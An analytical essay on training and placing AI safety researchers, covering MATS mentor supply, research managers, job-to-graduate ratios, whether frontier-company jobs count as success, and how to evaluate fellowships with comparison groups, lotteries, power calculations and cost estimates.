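AI safety may not lack willing mentors. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Its number of mentors has also grown faster than its number of fellows. In summer 2023 it had 15 mentors and 60 fellows (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), and it now has about 100 mentors and 120 fellows, though some of these mentors share a group.

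Money has sometimes been a tighter limit than the number of mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it fund about 18 more.

Employers who say they lack supervisors may still be right, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A MATS mentor gets about 12 weeks of free research help and doesn't have to hire anyone afterwards, while an employer needs somebody who will correct a newcomer's work for years. Many of the rejected mentors may also be too junior for that, or may work on research that MATS doesn't want to expand.

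Governance mentors were harder to find, at least at first. MATS approached seven governance researchers in 2023 and found one interested in mentoring. Before its 2024 programmes, it contacted another 25, asked them to tell their colleagues, and received seven expressions of interest. Many potential mentors were already working with other fellowships.

The 27% figure doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have been bad mentors. To test this, MATS could randomly choose a few mentor applicants from just below its cut-off and assign one fellow to each, with an experienced mentor reading the drafts. If those fellows did about as well as the others, there would be more usable mentors than people in the field think.

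### What research managers add

Research managers could let each mentor take more fellows by doing part of the mentor's work. MATS tested this in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each fellow, then sent Perez a summary of their progress and problems. In the next cohort, most fellows had a research manager, and MATS asked everyone to estimate how much time this had saved.

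The median mentor gained four productive hours over ten weeks, and the average was about nine. Supervising another fellow would have taken 20 hours, since the median fellow had two hours a week with a mentor. Together, the mentors who answered gained about 130 hours, enough to supervise six or seven extra fellows in a cohort of 63.

Fellows gained more than mentors, with a median of 10 hours and an average of 21. One reason is that 57% of mentors said they probably would not have spent time on this support themselves, so research managers mostly added help that fellows would otherwise have gone without. These figures are all guesses by people who liked the service, but the low figure for mentors is believable because they had no reason to understate it.

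Research managers may take over more of a mentor's work later in a fellowship. MATS found that fellows in the 2024 extension valued research managers more than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved by then. A programme could move mentors on to new fellows after the first few months, while having them meet their earlier fellows monthly for decisions that need a researcher.

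Research management also suits people from other professions. MATS now lists more than 25 research managers, including a former actuary, a former US diplomat and a man who spent seven years analysing data for a baseball team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, but adds that such managers are particularly hard to find. However, 40% of mentors with a research manager wanted one with more research experience.

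### What happens in larger groups

In the winter survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would have come out of their own projects.

The best evidence on trainees comes from universities. In 2025 Yanmeng Xing and colleagues reported that researchers who had trained in larger groups were less likely to stay in academia, but that those who stayed did better work by the usual measures. Larger groups may teach some people very well and neglect the rest, or they may lose their weaker members, which would raise the average among those who remain. Either way, a programme that doubles the size of its groups can't assume that the same share of trainees will go on to mentor.

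In an earlier study of mathematicians, R. Dean Malmgren and colleagues counted how many students each mentor's students went on to train. Among the most prolific mentors, students supervised in the first third of the mentor's career later trained 29% more students than expected, while those supervised in the last third trained 31% fewer. Busy senior mentors may have had less time for each student, but they may also have attracted a different kind of student by then.

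Evidence from MATS can't settle the question for AI safety, because its groups have been shrinking. But larger groups would probably leave more mentors overstretched, and MATS alumni found overstretched mentors the least useful. A programme that wants larger groups could start with shared projects, as at LASR Labs, and with mentors who ask for more fellows. It should also record how many hours of mentoring each fellow receives.

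### New mentors, senior entrants and longer extensions

Training alumni to mentor takes little time, since the courses that medical schools have tried last about a day. Finding alumni with time to spare is harder. A programme could ask everyone who finished two or more years ago to supervise a fellow jointly with the senior researcher who mentored them. The alumnus would hold the weekly meetings, and the senior researcher would read the research plan and the final draft. This would take the senior researcher only a few hours, and they could catch mistakes the alumnus might otherwise pass on.

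Senior people from other fields may already know how to manage others, but they often struggle to get hired in AI safety. One of 18 experienced professionals interviewed about trying to enter the field described going through eight selection stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Some hiring organisations admitted they found it hard to judge experience from outside the field. A three-month post as a research manager, or as deputy to the head of a small team, would give both the candidate and the employer better evidence than another interview.

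Longer extensions help fellows finish their research. About 75% of fellows in the 2024 extension published something, and many said the extension was the only part of the programme in which they had produced work that others could judge. But longer extensions also delay the job search. Five months after the 2024 extension ended, of the 18 alumni who answered MATS's questions, 3 were unemployed, 6 were doing independent research and 4 were studying for a doctorate. MATS found nobody who had clearly achieved a plan to join a leading AI company, though one person had joined such a company in a role outside safety.

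An extension increases the supply of supervisors only if it makes fellows more likely to become mentors or ready to do so sooner. A fellow in the last three months could help supervise a newcomer, which would give the fellow some practice before anyone depends on them.

### How many graduates there are for each job

Weronika (2026) counted 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, over the three years to March 2026. The board tagged 1,571 of them, or about 520 a year, as needing research skills. If postings continue at that rate and 2,000 to 2,500 people finish research fellowships in 2026, there will be four or five people finishing fellowships for each research posting.

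This ratio may overstate the competition for jobs, because many jobs never appear on the board, one posting may cover several hires, and the average may be out of date if the board has grown. But fellows also compete with people who never took a fellowship, and many postings need more experience than a fellow has. Many fellows don't need a job straight away, because they are students, already employed or about to start another fellowship. Even if only half are looking, there are still at least two for every research posting.

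A second estimate gives a similar number of openings. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found that the non-technical part of the field was growing by about 30% a year. If the technical part has 1,200 staff, grows at the same rate and loses 10% of its people a year, it would have about 480 openings a year. Both estimates describe the recent past, and employers expect to need fewer junior staff as AI takes over routine work.

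Outside research, job openings appear to outnumber trainees. Kairos and Constellation estimate that about seven fellowships will train around 300 people for non-research work this year, and the job board carried nearly 700 postings a year without a research tag. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because those postings include software engineering and information security, which these fellowships mostly don't teach. But Kairos and Constellation also report that a research posting typically gets dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research one often gets between none and five. They were launching a programme for generalists when they wrote this, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

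A funder who has to choose between adding 100 places to a research fellowship and improving routes into existing posts should probably choose the second.

### Work trials and mentor reports

Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship. Only three such trials fit into 12 weeks, so an employer would also have to take more people at once to screen that many. Because newcomers tend to need the most help in their first weeks, a trial would take a lot of supervision, which employers are short of.

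A month is also too short to tell whether someone can do research independently. Employers complained in the same interviews that even three-month projects often fail to separate people who can from those who do well only under close supervision. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone writes sound code, responds to criticism and works well with the team, but it would be a poor way to choose someone to lead a research agenda.

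Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has run a trial that needs less supervision per person. In late 2023 Nanda took 30 people into a five-week training phase for MATS. They had three weeks of lectures, reading groups and live demonstrations of research, then did a two-week project in pairs. Ten went on to the main programme, chosen mainly based on their projects. The other 20 had at least learned something, unlike most rejected applicants. An employer could copy this, provided it pays everyone. But a full-time trial excludes people who can't leave a job for a month, and an in-person one may exclude those who need a visa.

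Mentor reports take much less time. Employers told MATS Research that academic references were nearly useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted a standard report from a mentor they knew, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

A form with four headings won't be enough, because MATS's mentor ratings show a halo effect. The mentors also rate generously. According to MATS, 40% of the fellows rated in its ninth cohort averaged at least 8 out of 10, so an employer who sees an 8 can't tell whether the fellow stood out.

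It would be more useful to ask the mentor where the fellow ranks among everyone they have supervised, and to have them describe one decision the fellow made without help. The employer could report back after a year so that mentors learn whether their judgements were right. Mentors may still exaggerate to help a fellow they like, or hold back praise for someone they hope to hire. Fellows should be able to see and correct the factual parts of the assessment.

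### Placements and new organisations

A fellowship inside an employer leads most directly to a job, because the fellow's supervisors can also argue for hiring them. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. That rate is high, but the company was growing fast, and some of the fellows might have got a job there anyway.

Smaller employers may need outside money to do the same. A funder could pay a graduate's first-year salary at a nonprofit, but only if the nonprofit names a supervisor and says how many hours a week that person will spend on supervision. Otherwise the grant would pay for a job with little training. The funder should also ask what will happen in the second year, since CyberCorps showed that a promised career can go badly when the employer stops hiring.

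Graduates can also create jobs by founding organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have done so, and the extension's 2024 cohort produced one founder. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* offers a guess that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year and that perhaps just a few have much effect. It found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

In a 2024 discussion of MATS, one participant estimated the minimum cost of a new organisation at about $300,000, enough to employ three people for nine months. Another thought this estimate was low. At that price, employing 300 graduates would take 100 new organisations and $30 million, and all of them would need more money within a year. Most would also have no senior researcher, so their inexperienced founders and staff would have jobs but nobody in the organisation to correct their mistakes.

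Founders also depend on grantmakers to assess their plans, and only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they pass over promising projects because they have no time to assess them. An experienced researcher who becomes a grantmaker might therefore help more new organisations start, but would have less time to supervise the people who work in them.

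## Measuring whether a programme worked

Grantmakers with little time to assess a programme will often fall back on one figure, the share of its alumni who work in the field. To find out how much of that figure is due to the programme, its staff need to do five things, the first three of them before they send out any offers:

1. Decide what counts as success and when to measure it.
2. Record everyone who applied, including the people they reject.
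3. Choose a comparison group.
4. Follow both groups in the same way.
5. Report how many people in each group they could not trace.

### What to count and when

A trainee can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Someone who joins a nonprofit at once and leaves the field a year later counts as placed but not retained. Someone who goes back to finish a doctorate may look like a failed placement, yet be running a research team five years later. A programme could define its outcomes like this:

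| Outcome | Possible definition | Time since the admissions decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Has paid work of at least 20 hours a week in a role on a published list | 2 years |
| Retention | Still has such a role, with any employer | 5 years |
| Quality of work | Two outside experts rate the person's best recent work without knowing who attended | 3 years |
| Supervision of others | Has supervised at least one person for three months or more | 5 years |

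The two-year follow-up period starts at the admissions decision because rejected applicants have no graduation date. A three-month fellowship and a year's extension would both end within that time, so the programme doesn't count people it is still paying as placed.

Even measures of the same fellow's research can disagree. Reviewers at MATS score the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The scores were also almost unrelated to whether, or how much, fellows later published, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. MATS prefers mentors' ratings as a measure of performance, but those have faults too, including the halo effect.

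Staff who choose an outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever looks best. If a programme has no effect and its staff test four unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 19% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. It is safer to publish the choice of one main outcome in advance and treat the others as secondary.

The date of the count matters just as much, because older cohorts have had longer to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists at least one later paper for 26 of 42 fellows from the sixth cohort, but for only 12 of 87 from the ninth, who had about six months to publish. Counting only papers that appear within a fixed period after admission would give both cohorts the same amount of time.

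### Whether a job at a frontier AI company counts

Anyone listing the roles that count as success has to decide whether to include jobs at frontier AI companies. Many fellows want to work there, and some people in the field think they shouldn't.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. But he declines to condemn those who stay, and concedes that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that needs researchers.

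A month earlier, a safety researcher had left Anthropic for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped because they think continuing may make them part of enormous harm but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

The opposite case is that insiders can do things outsiders can't. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, argues that companies are unusually well placed to set good practice in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but doesn't consider this decisive, because one person's work can be worthwhile at a company that is harmful overall. Carlsmith also takes several objections seriously, including that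 Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues can change what people believe or are willing to say.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) recommends considering roles in safety research, governance, safe deployment and information security. Most other jobs, including sales and marketing, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up the AI race. The guide gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, since the company presumably chose the candidate it expected to do it best. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher who resigns will probably have a somewhat weaker replacement.

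So the dispute is largely about whether safety work inside a company reduces risk more than it speeds the company up, and whether the same person could do more elsewhere. Alumni data aren't enough to answer either question. Job titles don't help much, because some work both reduces risk and speeds the company up. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, MATS's 2024 survey report, lists three alumni under AI capabilities, the work of making models more powerful. It quotes one as working on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another as helping safety start-ups at an incubator. Only the third, who is on Anthropic's pretraining team, clearly fits the label.

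The definition can change the sign of a programme's effect, as these invented figures for two groups of 100 people show:

| Where people work after two years | Fellows | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety outside the frontier companies | 30 | 35 |
| Safety role at a frontier company | 35 | 15 |
| Other role at a frontier company | 5 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 30 | 40 |

A funder who counts safety roles anywhere would find 65 fellows in the field, compared with 50 people from the comparison group, a gain of 15. A funder persuaded by Bengio would find that the programme reduced the number of people working outside frontier companies by 5. A funder who counts any job at a frontier company would find a gain of 10.

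A programme can publish all four rows and let each funder apply its own view. Safety roles anywhere is a reasonable main outcome, provided the person sorting the job descriptions doesn't know who was a fellow. The comparison group is especially important here because some applicants were already heading for frontier companies. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, reports hearing of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into one. A fellowship that places such a person may have changed only when they started.

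### Finding a comparison group

MATS already keeps most of the records it would need. It gives each applicant an identifier, so analysts can link applications to mentors' ratings and later papers without seeing names. The records still need cleaning, because MATS found 54 duplicate entries across five cohorts. If one copy shows a rejection and the other an offer, the same person could be counted in both groups. The counts also need reconciling, since MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts 804 people at the mentor stage for summer 2026, but its description of the process gives about 600.

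The larger gap is that MATS tracks publications by alumni, not by the people it turned down. There are four common ways to study what happened to trainees, and they differ mainly in whom they leave out:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey | What alumni valued and why some left | What they would have done anyway, and what happened to people who didn't reply |
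| Public profiles | Where most people work, including many who ignore surveys | What they would have done anyway, unless the search includes similar applicants who were rejected |
| People just above and below a cut-off | The effect on those who barely got in | The effect on stronger applicants |
| Lottery among qualified applicants | The average effect on everyone in the draw | The effect on people outside the draw |

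An alumni survey is cheap and can explain what job titles don't show, such as why somebody left. But people tend to credit a programme they enjoyed. In Davidovich and Washington's survey of leadership fellowships, 86% of respondents who had faced barriers said the fellowship or its community had helped with them. The survey did not include similar people without a fellowship, whose barriers may also have eased.

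Searching public profiles doesn't depend on people replying, and staff can search for rejected applicants as easily as for fellows. It works badly for people who keep no profile or can't describe their work, which may include many in government security jobs. Staff also need a written definition of working in AI safety, which the hand count of 647 fellowship profiles lacked. Even with a careful search, comparing fellows with all rejected applicants will overstate the programme's effect unless analysts adjust for differences between the groups, as researchers did for the NIH's wartime programme. Some bias may remain after the adjustment.

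Regression discontinuity removes much of the bias from selective admission by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off score. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a jump in career outcomes at 70 is probably due to admission. The method fails if reviewers raise the scores of applicants they favour to get them over the cut-off. It also usually needs several times as many people as a lottery, because only applicants near the cut-off are comparable.

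The cut-off also has to determine who is admitted. MATS used a total score to choose who reached its mentor stage, but only 126 of the 804 people who reached that stage, or 16%, received an offer. If the fellowship raised a participant's chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points, the average chance among everyone who passed the cut-off would rise by only about 2.4 points. Detecting that difference would take roughly 7,000 people on each side of the cut-off. It would be better to compare the last person on each mentor's list to get an offer with the first on the waiting list, since the two may be almost equally good.

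### A lottery among qualified applicants

A lottery makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as persistence or family money. It can be limited to some of the applicants. In summer 2026 MATS mentors ranked 189 people they were willing to take. MATS could have admitted the 60 strongest outright and drawn another 60 from the remaining 129, leaving 69 for comparison. Each draw would have to be among people the same mentor would accept, or fellows might end up with mentors who work on something else.

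The obvious objection to selecting applicants at random is that a programme owes them its best judgement. Someone who spent 40 hours on an application may reasonably resent losing a place to chance. If AI risks are urgent, turning away the better researcher for the sake of a study could also do real harm.

A lottery changes who gets the scarce places without changing how many there are. It also loses little useful judgement when candidates are close. Application data predicted MATS mentors' ratings only weakly. Similarly, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that among people training as both doctors and scientists, application measures did not predict who would later work in a research-oriented institution, or how much time those who did would give to research.

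Both findings concern people who had already been admitted, so they support a lottery only among applicants whom mentors have judged good enough, not across the whole pool. Outstanding candidates should be admitted without a draw. The programme should describe the lottery on the application form, fill every place it can afford, and offer those who lose something useful, such as an introduction to another fellowship. CeMENT, the workshop for economists, filled its places by lottery for ten years. Applicants who object can apply elsewhere, though that is a weaker defence for a programme with few rivals.

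### How many people a comparison needs

A small study can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as they expect, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two groups of equal size, tested at the 5% level, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group in the field and p₂ is the share of the fellows. For a rise from 50% to 65%, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275), or 3.75. Dividing by 0.15 squared gives 167 people per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, because the difference is squared. Detecting a rise to 70% takes 93 people per group, while a rise to 60% takes 388 and a rise to 55% takes 1,565.

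Comparing a MATS cohort of 120 fellows with the 63 people on its waiting list would reliably detect only a difference of about 21 percentage points or more, for instance 50% against 71%. Few programmes are likely to have an effect that large. Finding no significant difference in a single cohort therefore does not show that the fellowship is useless.

A comparison that pooled two such cohorts could detect a difference of about 15 points, and one that pooled three could detect about 12 or 13. With three cohorts a year, MATS could enrol enough people within a year and have placement results two years later. ERA and Pivotal are much smaller and would need to pool their results with each other or with MATS, after agreeing on which outcome to measure and when. Larger numbers would reduce the effect of chance, but the comparison would probably still overstate the programme's effect because the people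 on a waiting list were the mentors' second choices.

Some people in the comparison group will join another fellowship. If that raised the share of the group working in the field from 50% to 55%, the difference between the two groups would shrink from 15 points to 10, and the study would need more than twice as many people to detect it. Analysts shouldn't drop the people who joined another fellowship, because they are probably among the keenest. With them included, the comparison measures what this fellowship adds when others exist, which is what its funder needs to know, but not what fellowships add compared with having none.

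### People who can't be traced

Alumni are easier to find than rejected applicants, because they know the staff and have reason to reply. This alone can make a programme look effective. Suppose a programme has no effect and half of each group works in the field. Staff find 95% of the alumni who do, but only 70% of the rejected applicants who do. If they count everyone they can't find as working outside the field, they will report that 47.5% of alumni and 35% of rejected applicants work in it, a difference of 12.5 points.

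Blank answers cause the same problem within a survey. *Where do MATS alumni go?* treats a missing answer about funding as "no funding". That may be right for most people who skipped the question, but readers can't tell how many skipped it.

The honest way to report missing people is to show how much they could change the answer. In this hypothetical study, each group has 170 people:

| | Fellows | Comparison group |
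|---|---|---|
| Traced | 150 | 130 |
| Of those, in the field | 98 (65%) | 65 (50%) |
| Not traced | 20 | 40 |

Data from the people traced suggest that the programme raised the share in the field by 15 points. The true effect would be a drop of about 4 points if none of the missing fellows and all of the missing comparison group were in the field, and a gain of about 31 if the reverse were true. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows why tracing another 30 people can be more useful than adding another outcome to the survey.

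Programmes can make tracing easier by asking on the application form for a permanent email address and permission to get in touch for five years. Staff can keep the follow-up to two or three questions, pay both groups the same amount for answering, and search public profiles for anyone who doesn't reply. They should make the same number of attempts to reach people in each group, and expect to need several, since even CyberCorps struggled to get replies from its graduates.

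### What each additional professional costs

A funder with an estimate of a programme's effect can work out how much it paid for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field. Every figure in this example is hypothetical. A programme trains 100 fellows and spends $60,000 on each, including the stipend, housing, computing and staff, for a total of $6 million. Each fellow takes up 30 hours that a mentor would have spent on research worth $150 an hour, so $450,000 of mentors' research is lost. Each fellow also produces research worth $15,000 to the funder, for a total of $1.5 million. The net cost is $4.95 million.

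| Fellows who would not otherwise have entered | Cost per additional person, spending only | With mentors' lost time | After subtracting the value of fellows' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $600,000 | $645,000 | $495,000 |
| 20 | $300,000 | $322,500 | $247,500 |
| 30 | $200,000 | $215,000 | $165,000 |

The number of additional people matters far more here than the two adjustments, and it is also the hardest figure to estimate. If a study pooled two cohorts of MATS's size and found a gain of 20 fellows in 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 30. That range would include every row of the table, though it would rule out the possibility that the programme added nobody.

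Both adjustments depend on what would have happened otherwise. A fellow who would have done equally good research in a doctorate that summer adds nothing by doing it at the fellowship. Mentors' time may also be worth much more than $150 an hour if the field is shortest of supervisors. At $1,000 an hour, the time they spend on the programme would be worth $3 million, and the net cost for each of 20 additional people would rise from $247,500 to $375,000.

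Counting the fellows who enter the field also ignores how long they stay and how soon they start. Suppose 80 of the 100 fellows enter the field, including the 20 who would not otherwise have done so, and those 20 stay for an average of four years. The programme has added 80 years of work at about $62,000 a year, excluding salaries. If it also brought the other 60 into the field six months earlier, it added another 30 years, and the cost falls to about $45,000 a year.

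A comparison of applicants can't show whether the fellows took jobs that someone else would have filled. This could be common when several people compete for each research post. If employers would have hired someone equally good for 10 of the 20 posts, the field gained only 10 people, at a cost of $495,000 each. Asking the employers who hired fellows about their runners-up would give a rough idea of how often this happens.
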